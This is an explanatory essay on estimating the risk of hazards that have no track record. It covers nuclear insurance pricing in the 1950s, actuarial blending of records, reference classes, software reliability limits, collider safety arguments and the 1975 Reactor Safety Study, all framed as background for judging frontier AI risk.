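# Estimating new risks from old data: how risk figures carry over to hazards with no track record, and what this means for frontier AI

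## What it means to estimate a new risk from old data

Risk estimates usually start from counts of past losses. To set a premium for a 24-year-old with a small hatchback, a car insurer looks up what it paid in claims for thousands of similar drivers in earlier years. It can't tell whether this driver will crash, but claims across the whole group come out close to what past years led it to expect. This method doesn't work for a technology that has never failed badly, because there are no claims to count. An insurer asked to cover one must base its price on something other than the technology's own record.

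American liability insurers got such a request in the mid-1950s. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, which soon asked for $50 million to $100 million of cover, when insurers considered a $5 million policy large. By 1959, according to Butler's *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, more than 200 insurers had joined two pools that could together provide $60 million of cover for a single reactor. The pools had had no losses in about two years of business, while cars were killing about 40,000 people a year.

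The insurers looked first at a 1957 report on reactor accidents from the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal body in charge of nuclear power. An accompanying letter gave experts' views on the yearly chance of a serious accident at one large reactor. Some thought the subject too vague for numbers. Others shared that doubt but mentioned figures from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The insurers then considered the suspension bridges around New York and the big ocean liners, which are also worth a great deal and seldom lost, but drew nothing conclusive from either. They also looked at what banks charge for stand-by loans, which are promises to lend money on demand. In the end they imagined a standard reactor, scored every real one against it on five features such as power level and location, and quoted between $30,500 and $364,000 a year for the full $60 million. Butler wrote that nobody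 denied they had set these prices largely by instinct.

Insurers now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence, and many are trying to avoid covering it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. It lists missing data on the frequency and size of losses among the obstacles to pricing. Governments and the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, cannot withdraw in the same way. They want some estimate of catastrophic harm before any has happened, so existing estimates, including the much-disputed probabilities of human extinction, cannot be based on a count of past cases.

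### Hazard, risk and base rate

A hazard is a source of possible harm. In its glossary, the Society for Risk Analysis (2018) counts explosions, toxic materials, pathogens and messages that spread panic as hazards. Risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. OPSS, Britain's product-safety regulator, defines risk as a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm.

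Specialists have never agreed on one definition of risk, and the Society for Risk Analysis accepts seven. It also lists several ways to describe a risk. One is a set of triplets (*s*, *p*, *c*), each giving a scenario, its probability and its consequence. Another records the consequences, the uncertainty about them and the background knowledge behind both, *K*, with a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. *K* is easy to lose when a number from one field is used in another.

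Probability has two meanings. In the frequentist sense, it is the fraction of times an event would occur if the same situation were repeated endlessly. Nobody can observe that fraction, so analysts estimate it from records. In the subjective sense, it is a degree of belief. A person might say, for example, that they are as unsure of an event as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 5 percent of the balls are red. For the young driver, the two senses nearly coincide because the insurer's belief follows the record. From here on, "new hazard" means a danger that has not yet caused the harm in question. Nobody can count how often it causes that harm, so its probability can only be a degree of belief. An analyst who borrows a figure for it turns a frequency from one field into a degree of belief about another, even though the number stays the same.

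A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the risk of a new one, and the base rate is how often the event occurred in that class. The driver's reference class might be everyone under 25 with a small car, or equally everyone in the same town or everyone with the same model of car. Each class has its own base rate, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. A source domain is the field with abundant data that an estimate comes from. Transfer means using a figure, model or skill from a source domain to estimate the risk of a new hazard.

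Actuaries routinely estimate new risks from old data and have a written rule for it. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25* (2013) distinguishes "subject experience", the record of the risk being priced, from "relevant experience", other data that in the actuary's judgement can predict that risk. The relevant data should resemble the subject experience in traits such as the frequency and severity of claims. The actuary should leave out data that cannot be adjusted to be similar enough. Where no relevant data exist, the actuary relies on professional judgement.

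One common procedure blends the two records by a weighted average:

estimate = *Z* × (own record) + (1 − *Z*) × (borrowed record), with *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the volume of the risk's own experience, and the actuary can derive *k* from the variances in the two sets of data. As *n* grows, *Z* approaches 1 and the borrowed record's weight falls toward zero. For a technology with no record at all, *n* is zero, so *Z* is zero whatever the value of *k*, and the estimate is the borrowed figure. The formula gives that figure whether the borrowed record matches the new risk closely or poorly, so the actuary has to judge the match before doing the calculation.

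### Four kinds of transfer

The simplest figure to borrow from old data is a base rate. For example, an analyst might use the share of past medicines that regulators later withdrew as the chance that a medicine of an entirely new type will be withdrawn. This assumes that the new case is much like a random draw from the old ones.

Sometimes a new system resembles no existing one as a whole, but its parts are familiar. Engineers then use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance that a system fails from the chances of the steps that lead to failure. For example, they might use the failure rates of pumps in oil refineries to estimate how often an untried type of reactor would lose its cooling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main pump fails in one year out of 1,000 and the backup fails one time in 100 when needed. Multiplying these gives one loss of cooling in 100,000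 years. This figure is right only if the two failures are independent. If a flood also disables both pumps once in 10,000 years, the figure becomes eleven times as high, even though the pump records are still correct. Engineers therefore also need a model of how the components fail together, and the refinery records may not help them build it.

An analyst can use the same arithmetic for deliberate attacks, multiplying the number of groups that try by each group's chance of success and the damage a successful attack would cause. The analyst then adjusts for uplift, which is the increase in attempts, chance of success or damage due to AI.

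A third practice is to extend a dose or severity curve beyond the data. Toxicologists do this when they use the effects of large doses of a chemical on rats to estimate the effect of a trace of it on people, and hydrologists do it when they estimate the size of a thousand-year flood from sixty years of river readings. The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve where there are no measurements. If a chemical gives tumours to one rat in ten, and people take in a thousandth of the rats' dose, a straight line through zero puts the human risk at one in 10,000, while a curve on which risk rises with the square of the dose fits the same observation and puts it at one in ten million. Both estimates also assume that people respond to the chemical as rats do.

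Last, people carry over a forecaster's record of accuracy from one field to another. Superforecasters are people who have made unusually accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. A research group might ask them for the chance of a catastrophe before 2100 because they did well on questions about next year's elections. The group is then carrying over a reason for trusting the answer, rather than a rate or a curve.

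Such answers often come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. The organisers usually define the event in writing, collect separate answers before any discussion and combine them by a rule fixed in advance. Elicitation also fills gaps in the other methods. For example, if no refinery has recorded how a valve behaves under radiation, an engineer may ask six specialists and use their median estimate in the model. A single published risk figure can therefore combine several kinds of transfer with some judgement.

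### Sampling error and transfer uncertainty

False precision means stating an estimate more exactly, or with a narrower range, than the evidence warrants. Extra decimal places are easy to spot, but an overly narrow range is harder to notice because it may be the correct answer to a different question.

If 500 of an insurer's 10,000 drivers make a claim in a year, the base rate is 5 percent, and the usual formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 4.6 to 5.4 percent. This interval reflects sampling error, which arises because the insurer has seen only some of the drivers it might have seen. With a million drivers and the same share of claims, the interval shrinks to between 4.96 and 5.04 percent. Now suppose the insurer decides to cover electric scooters, about which it knows nothing, and uses the figure for cars. If scooter riders might plausibly claim anywhere from a third as often as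 drivers to three times as often, the range for scooters should run from under 2 percent to 15 percent, even with data on a million drivers.

That second doubt is transfer uncertainty: uncertainty about how far the new hazard differs from the source domain. If the two kinds of error are independent, their variances add, most conveniently on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling and a halving are steps of equal size:

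total variance ≈ *s*²/*n* + *t*²

The first term is the sampling variance, which falls towards zero as the number of records *n* grows. The second is the variance due to the difference between the fields, which does not depend on *n*. More car data therefore shrinks the first term but hardly changes the total. The car records also contain no information about *t*, so an analyst has to estimate it from another source, such as how far off similar transfers have been in the past, or guess it and say that it is a guess.

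When there are several source domains, the differences among them give some idea of *t*. Suppose an analyst has the accident rates of ten earlier technologies. The interval for their *average* rate narrows as the analyst adds more technologies. A predictive interval, the range within which the rate of one new case should lie, also includes the spread among the technologies, so it stays roughly as wide as that spread no matter how many are added. Only the predictive interval is useful for a question about one new technology, and using it means assuming that the new technology belongs in the same group as the earlier ones.

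### A test for inherited false precision

An estimate inherits false precision when it both takes a figure from a source domain and states a range that leaves out transfer uncertainty. A figure with no range counts as having a range of zero width, unless whoever published it explained in words how far off it might be.

The stand-by loans of the nuclear insurers are a good trial case. Banks charged between a quarter and a half of one percent for their promise to lend, or $150,000 to $300,000 a year on $60 million. The insurers used this comparison to judge what an underwriter should charge for putting so much money at risk, however remote the danger, and Butler was frank about how little they knew. The range reflects how bank charges vary from loan to loan and doesn't allow for the difference between a reactor and a borrower, so the insurers would have failed the test if they had published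 it as the range for the cost of reactor accidents.

The odds from the Atomic Energy Commission's experts, as Butler relays them, rest on judgement rather than a borrowed rate, and the highest is ten thousand times the lowest. They do not fail the test, but they may still be worthless, because the experts could share a blind spot or have had no basis for any number. An analyst can repair inherited false precision by widening the range or finding a closer source domain, but widening the range around a guess that has no basis does not supply one. Superforecasters' forecasts usually rest on judgement too. They fail the test when someone takes the average error on short-range questions and uses it as the margin of error on a forecast for 2100, because that margin is a borrowed figure.

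The test also doesn't show whether an estimate is too high or too low. Car claims would overstate the danger of a delivery robot that moves at walking pace, and they might badly understate the danger of a fleet whose shared software can fail everywhere at once. The nuclear premiums could have been wrong either way. The pools set aside about 70 percent of what they collected and promised to return after ten years whatever they had not spent on losses. *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* (McClure, 1968) reports losses of about $112,000 between 1957 and 1967, against nearly $12 million set aside. Policyholders got back about 99 percent of the money reserved from the first two years of business.

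Although this looks like gross overpricing, McClure held that the pools still did not know whether their premiums were too high or too low, and some rough arithmetic supports him. At the end of 1966 the pools insured seven power reactors. If all seven had run for ten years, they would have accumulated 70 reactor-years without a major accident. If the yearly chance of a major accident was one in 100,000 per reactor, a clean record was almost certain. If the chance was one in 100, the record would still be clean about half the time, so ten years without an accident shift the odds between these two possibilities by a factor of only two. A $60 million loss would cost an insurer an average of $600 per reactor per year at the lower chance and $600,000 at the higher, which is well above the highest premium the pools had quoted by 1959.

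## When theory allows a borrowed estimate

For a technology with no record, the actuaries' weighting formula returns the borrowed figure whether or not it fits. Statisticians call the condition for a good fit exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable for an analyst if, before seeing their data, she has no reason to tell one from another. Suppose she is about to learn the accident rates of twenty established technologies and one new one. If she gives each of them a one in 21 chance of having the worst rate, and the new one the same chance of taking any other rank, she can treat it as an ordinary member of the group. If she would give the new one different odds, she knows something that sets it apart, and the group's record doesn't apply to it without adjustment.

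Mathematically, the joint probability she gives to the 21 rates must stay the same however she reorders them. The condition is about her knowledge, so the technologies may differ enormously. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that anyone who judges an endless series of cases exchangeable must reason as if each were a random draw from one unknown distribution. The old cases show roughly what that distribution looks like, and the new case is one more draw from it.

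An analyst can sometimes borrow an estimate despite a known difference between the technologies. If the new technology runs at high pressure and the older ones ran at various pressures, she can let the accident rate depend on pressure and judge whether the new case is exchangeable with the rest after that adjustment. She can't do this for a trait that none of the older technologies had. If only the new one has software at the controls, data on the other twenty contain no information about how software affects the rate.

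### A worked example with a hierarchical model

Once an analyst judges the cases exchangeable, she can use a hierarchical model, which separates luck from real differences between technologies:

accidents of technology *i* ~ Poisson(*λᵢ* × years of use)

ln *λᵢ* ~ Normal(*μ*, *σ*²)

In the first line, *λᵢ* is a technology's true yearly accident rate, and the Poisson distribution describes how its number of accidents varies by chance around the expected number. The second line describes how the true rates differ between technologies: their logarithms follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, so the rates follow a lognormal distribution. If a new technology is exchangeable with the old ones, its rate comes from this same distribution.

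Suppose pooled records show 100 accidents in 100,000 system-years, where a system-year is one installation running for a year. The pooled rate is one in 1,000 a year. A count of 100 random events has a standard deviation of about 10, so the 95 percent interval extends about 20 percent either side of the pooled rate. Suppose also that one in 1,000 is the median rate across technologies, and that 90 percent of technologies have rates within a factor of 30 of it in either direction. The 90 percent predictive interval for a new technology then runs from one in 30,000 to about one in 33 a year, and its top is 900 times its bottom. An analyst who applied the 20 percent margin to the new technology would greatly understate the uncertainty, even if the arithmetic were correct.

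The expected rate for the new technology is also well above the median, because a few very dangerous technologies pull the average up. In a bell curve, 90 percent of cases lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so a factor of 30 either way gives a *σ* of ln 30 / 1.645, or about 2.07. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times e^(*σ*²/2), here about 8.5 times the median, or 8.5 accidents per 1,000 system-years. That multiple depends heavily on the spread. It would be 2.7 with a factor of 10 either way and about 50 with a factor of 100.

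Real records would probably not give the median directly, because total accidents divided by total years estimates the *mean* of the rates. If every technology had run for equally long, the worst tenth would have caused nearly four fifths of the accidents. An analyst who has only the pooled figure of one in 1,000 should therefore treat it as the mean, which puts the median at about one in 8,500 and the predictive interval at roughly one in 250,000 to one in 280. The ratio between the ends of the interval is the same as before, but both ends are about eight times lower. Confusing the mean with the median can make a new technology look much more dangerous or much safer than the records justify.

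The 20 percent margin applies only to the technologies in the records. With rates this uneven, a simple average would need to cover about 7,000 technologies to come within 20 percent of the mean for the whole population. No analyst has that many comparable technologies, so in practice analysts estimate *σ* from a handful of cases or from judgement.

Software engineers often argue that a new program is trustworthy because its maker's earlier programs were. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, pointed out that this argument is subject to transfer uncertainty as well as sampling error. They knew of no convincing way to measure whether a new program is similar enough to the old ones for their record to apply. They asked, for instance, how similar building an automatic landing system is to building fly-by-wire controls, in which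 a computer passes the pilot's commands to the aircraft's control surfaces.

Even if the new program does belong, a short run of successes proves little. Someone who starts with no opinion about a method and sees it succeed in all *n* attempts should give the next attempt a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding. After ten successes, the chance that the eleventh project falls short is still one in 12. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was probably optimistic, because real projects are less alike than the formula assumes.

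### What a clean record can show

An analyst who distrusts borrowed figures might prefer the technology's own record, even if it contains no accidents. If accidents arrive at a constant rate *λ* per year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*λn*). The usual 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

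Three years without a catastrophe therefore exclude only rates above about one a year. Even the nuclear pools' 70 clean reactor-years, a generous count, exclude only rates above one in 23 per reactor-year. These limits are upper bounds, and the true risk may be far lower. If a technology with three clean years had a true rate of one in a million a year, quoting the limit as the risk would overstate it a millionfold.

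The derivation also assumes that the technology stays the same. When programmers repair a fault, they may introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time. Strictly speaking, the old version's years without failure are borrowed evidence about the new one.

Engineers often can't test a system for long enough to show that its failure rate is very low. The most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. By the formula above, showing this from a clean record takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a system which just meets it would still have about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

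Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long a tester would wait for a single failure. If a system had a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, one copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With ten copies, about as many as a project can usually afford, the average wait for the first failure would be 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would be 114 years.

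Bayesian statistics, which starts from an opinion and revises it as data arrive, does not remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini describe the initial opinion about a failure rate with two numbers, *a* and *b*, where *a*/*b* is the expected rate. After *x* failures in *t* hours, the expected rate becomes (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *t*). This equals the actuaries' weighted average, with *t* as the volume of experience and *b* in place of *k*. For an observer with no initial opinion, *t* hours without failure give even odds that the next *t* hours will also be free of failure, so even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion such hours beforehand.

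### Attempts to get below the limit of testing

One way to save time is to measure how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its faults, and to extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six repairs, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure chance of about 3 in a million billion per input to meet the airliner-style target. They extended the line and found that the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. An analyst who relied on the line instead of testing would be extrapolating across eleven powers of ten from six data points.

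Redundancy may reduce failures, but how much depends on how often the parts fail together, as with the two pumps in a flood, and tests can't measure that at the rates that matter. In one design, three teams write the same program separately, and the computer goes with the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours at one input a second. Without independence, the chance of failure in any hour could be anything from zero to about 1 percent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would estimate a joint failure rate about a thousand times too low.

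Experiments give good reason to doubt that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe a study by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard to handle correctly, so when one team's version fails on such an input, at least one other probably does too.

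Some systems do escape the limit. If a program receives only one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli's arithmetic gives an expected wait for a failure of 1.3 years. Faster computers have since made large simulated tests easier to run. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) welcomed this but noted that more of the remaining doubt then concerns the test itself, such as whether the simulator behaves like the real environment and whether the test program recognises a wrong answer. They also complained that other writers had attributed to them a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had argued only that each kind of evidence can support claims up to some limit, which depends on the system and the money available.

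Requirements have meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor, had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, while the design proposed for a later reactor required no more than one failure in a billion. An engineer who claims to have met such a target must be relying mostly on what she believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand. She has to believe the odds are about even before she starts, because the test will barely change her mind.

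### Choosing the reference class

Beliefs that strong usually come from the record of similar things, so the reference class problem returns. In 1876 the English logician John Venn illustrated it with John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. Smith's estimated chance of living to 61 depends on whether the figures come from Englishmen of his age or from people with tuberculosis.

Philosophers long treated the reference class problem as one for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects every account of probability that gives real guidance, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. Someone who wants to base her beliefs about John Smith on evidence still has to decide which evidence about which people counts. Hájek proposed treating all probabilities as conditional.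 Smith then has one chance of survival *given* that he is an Englishman of fifty and another *given* that he has tuberculosis, and the two don't conflict. Hájek conceded that this leaves the practical question open, since Smith's insurer still needs one number.

Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who gave the problem its name, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible for life insurance. A narrower class has members more like the new case, which reduces transfer uncertainty, but it also has fewer records, which increases sampling error. This trade-off is severe for a new hazard, because the narrowest class contains only the new technology and has no accidents to count. Suppose the technology in the worked example has a few close relatives with 300 accident-free years between them. The zero-event limit for this narrow class is one in 100 a year,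 ten times the pooled rate of the broad class. With so short a record, we can't tell whether the relatives are far safer than the rest of the broad class or somewhat more dangerous.

Another proposal is to use the class of all cases that share every relevant feature with the new one, where a feature is relevant if the rate varies with it. A house buyer can learn from thousands of sales that the number of bathrooms affects the price and the seller's eye colour doesn't, but nobody can check relevance this way for a harm that has never happened. A hierarchical model makes the choice of class matter less by nesting narrow classes inside broad ones and estimating from the data how much they differ, but the analyst still has to decide which cases belong in the broadest class and which traits define the classes within it.

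Making many predictions also helps. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a paper in *Philosophy of Science*, statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who predicts many cases at once, though they can't solve it for any single case. A car insurer, for example, can compare its predictions with outcomes in many overlapping groups of drivers and correct them. Someone estimating the risk of a single new technology can't do this, because they have only one case and no outcome to compare with their prediction.

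### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers of biology have studied the same difficulty in animal experiments. Before a toxicologist applies results from rats to people, she has to know that rats resemble people in the ways that matter to the chemical's effect. But to be sure of that, it seems she must already know what the chemical does to people, which would make the rat experiment unnecessary. Daniel Steel called this the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

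The circle also arises outside animal studies. In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi examines several methods that economists use to apply the results of a policy experiment to a different population. He argues that these methods need so much information about the second population that economists could work out the policy's effect from that information alone. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott sees many of the difficulties in research on language models as questions about how far findings extend.

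Steel replies that partial knowledge of the target can be enough if it is knowledge of the mechanism. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal studies, describes the method, called comparative process tracing. An investigator first works out the steps by which the cause produces its effect in the animal, then compares animal and human only at the steps where they are likely to differ. Differences at early steps tend to show up at later ones, so a comparison at one late step can cover several earlier ones.

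For example, aflatoxin, a poison from a mould that grows on peanuts and maize, causes liver cancer in rats but hardly affects mice. The liver turns it into a reactive form that damages DNA, and mice have an enzyme that quickly makes this form harmless. Scientists can test human liver samples for the same protection without giving anyone the poison. They find little of it, so on this point rats are the better guide. This supports applying the rat findings to people, but it is far from enough to establish a human cancer rate.

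This resolves the circle when the question is whether an effect exists. Estimating the size of the effect is harder, because the investigator then needs to know how much each step differs between the species, and errors multiply along the chain. Knowing that a new technology shares a mechanism with an old one might establish that it can fail in the same way, yet leave its rate of failure uncertain by a factor of 100. In the hierarchical model, such knowledge helps justify putting the new case in the group but may not narrow the spread much.

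Partial knowledge of how a system works also supports much stronger conclusions in some fields than in others. A structural engineer can test a beam with a load heavier than any it will carry in use and infer that it will bear an ordinary load, because steel responds continuously to stress over the relevant range. Littlewood and Strigini observed that this inference does not work for software. Changing one digit of the input can turn a program's output from correct to disastrous, and there is often no quantity like weight or heat that an engineer could increase to make a test harsher than actual use.

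### When the argument may be wrong

However carefully an analyst justifies a transfer, her justification may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small probabilities. The three, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started from the observation that a safety report gives the chance of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* stands for the soundness of the argument, the chance that matters is

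P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

where the bar means "given that". Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is also one in 1,000. The first term comes to just under one in a billion. The second is one in 1,000 times one in 1,000, or one in a million. The total is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

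A one in 1,000 chance that a scientific argument is wrong is not a harsh assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with serious errors should be higher. For calculation errors, they use data from hospitals, where 1 to 2 percent of drug doses are wrong. These figures are themselves borrowed base rates, and physicists checking a safety report may be more careful than biomedical researchers or hospital staff, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. But their conclusion would hold even if the argument had only a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong, because the second term would still be ten times the report's figure.

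They also distinguish three ways a report can be unsound. It can rest on an inadequate theory, apply a good theory through an inadequate model, or contain a calculation error. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo test to produce an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, and it produced 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out reactions of one form of lithium that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin, who put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, lacked a piece of the theory, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from within.

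### The collider case

Ord and colleagues tested the formula on particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in 2000, some people feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical specks of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists answered by carrying over evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider produces, without destroying it.

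A cosmic ray hits matter at rest, so any strangelet it made would fly off at great speed and probably do nothing, whereas two collider beams that meet head-on could leave a slow one behind. Dar, De Rújula and colleagues therefore based their 1999 analysis on collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Magnetic fields would slow the resulting strangelets, new stars would absorb them, and if they were dangerous, astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. From this, they calculated that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of collider operation.

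The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a flaw, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare. After allowing for this effect, they estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year.

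Ord and colleagues rightly use the episode to show that experts can miss a serious gap in an important safety argument. In this case the argument's conclusion still held, since the corrected limit was lower than the original one. A single case can't establish how often that happens, but it is relevant to the second term of the formula, which depends as much on the risk after an argument fails as on the chance that it fails.

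The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva addressed the fear of black holes with several layers of argument. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black holes would decay at once. If they didn't, known physics suggests that they would keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers some of the cases in which an earlier one is wrong. Ord and colleagues praised this design but wanted stronger assurance. To keep expected deaths below 1,000 in a world of 6.5 billion people, the total risk has to stay under about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000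 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster given that it is wrong has to be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no argument for a figure so low.

The collider has been smashing protons together since 2009, but its clean record is weak evidence that it is safe. Fifteen years without a disaster rule out only rates higher than one every five years, and if a disaster had happened, nobody would have survived to record it.

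In answering objections, Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument is, in general, as likely to lower a risk estimate as to raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Doubt should lower an estimate that catastrophe is nearly certain. For estimates in the middle, the effect depends on how likely the argument is to be wrong and what the risk would be if it were. If a calculation gives 10 percent but has an even chance of being wrong, and the risk would otherwise be 1 percent, the total is 5.5 percent.

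Another objection is that the formula would rule out dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. They reply that without a mechanism by which dropping the pencil could end the world, *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong, in which case the reader should take safety reports at face value, the reported risk of one in a billion still becomes about one in 10 million.

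### The risk that remains if the argument fails

The hardest quantity to find is P(*X* | not *A*). With the calculated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flawed argument at one in 1,000, it controls the result almost completely:

| Risk if the argument is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Certain catastrophe | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |

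Ord and colleagues acknowledge that people have very little idea what value to use, and they offer their own numbers as illustrations. Littlewood and Strigini had made a similar point about mathematical proofs that a program is correct. Someone who finds an error in such a proof learns nothing new about the program, which may fail constantly or hardly ever.

Engineers sometimes avoid the question by assuming the worst. Littlewood and Strigini describe the practice of counting every case in which an assumption breaks down as a system failure (the top row of the table). This gives a safe upper limit on the risk, and it works well when tests can show that the assumption almost always holds. For a possible global catastrophe, it would rule out nearly any new experiment, because no one can put the chance that a long argument is wrong below one in a billion.

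A second argument can lower the figure, as in the black hole case, but only if it is independent of the first. Two arguments from the same branch of physics may share an undiscovered error, just as three programs may fail on the same hard input.

The figure could in principle come from old data too. An analyst would collect past cases in which an expert argument for safety turned out to be wrong, and count how often the feared disaster followed. By the zero-event bound, about 3,000 such cases without a disaster would support a figure of one in 1,000. Nobody has such a list. Any such list would probably contain too many disasters, because people seldom look for errors in a safety argument when nothing went wrong. The bias would be the opposite for disasters that would kill everyone, since no list could include them. The analyst would also have to judge the new case exchangeable with the old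 ones, which is the judgement she was trying to support.

That leaves expert opinion, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) think will inevitably play a part in safety claims. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, they say experts should state their confidence in a claim as a probability alongside the claim. A report that did this would give its calculated risk, the chance that the calculation is wrong, and a range for the risk if it is wrong. The range might cover several powers of ten, but readers could see which part of the answer came from data and which from judgement.

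Some of the judgement can be checked. Ord and colleagues recommend looking at what a risk model implies about smaller, more common accidents, because a model that gets those wrong deserves less trust about large ones. Even a model that passes this check may fail for the most extreme events, because extending a severity curve assumes that large disasters arise in the same way as small ones. Reactor risk studies are well suited to this check because they give probabilities for individual component failures as well as for meltdowns, and reactors have now run long enough to have had both.

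## Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle: predictions against outcomes

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission could give insurers only its experts' widely varying estimates of the odds of a serious reactor accident. By the early 1970s it wanted to calculate those odds. As Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, who proposed adding up the probabilities of the many chains of component failures that could lead to disaster. His team spent three years and about $4 million on the work. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the project in January 1975 and published the results that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

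The team focused on core melts. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and if that heat isn't removed, the fuel melts and can release its radioactivity. American commercial reactors of the type under study had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the zero-event formula, that record rules out only rates above one core melt per 67 reactor-years, so the team had to build its estimate from the parts of a reactor.

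### From pumps and valves to a core-melt frequency

The calculation used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. The branch where the emergency cooling also fails ends in a core melt. A fault tree works backward from a system's failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it. If water can flow through either of two valves, both must jam shut to stop it, so the tree joins the two faults with an "and" and multiplies their probabilities, assuming they are independent. If the water has to pass through both valves, it stops when either one jams shut, so the tree joins the faults with an "or".

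The fault trees combined the failure rates of individual pumps, pipes and valves with the chances that operators or maintenance crews would make a mistake, to estimate each safety system's chance of failure. The event trees used those results to estimate the chance of each path to a core melt. Adding these gave the total chance of a core melt.

The young nuclear industry could supply only some of the failure rates, so the team took others from records of similar equipment outside the industry. The team also borrowed its methods from the Department of Defense and NASA. For the steel vessel that holds the core, it relied on experience with pressure vessels and concluded that a rupture was too unlikely to affect the total.

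The estimate was about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors the commission expected by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The team said its probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way, which gives a range from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

The team calculated that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant. They combined possible releases with weather records and census data in 140,000 ways, and estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people. The executive summary gave the same probability for a meteor killing that many.

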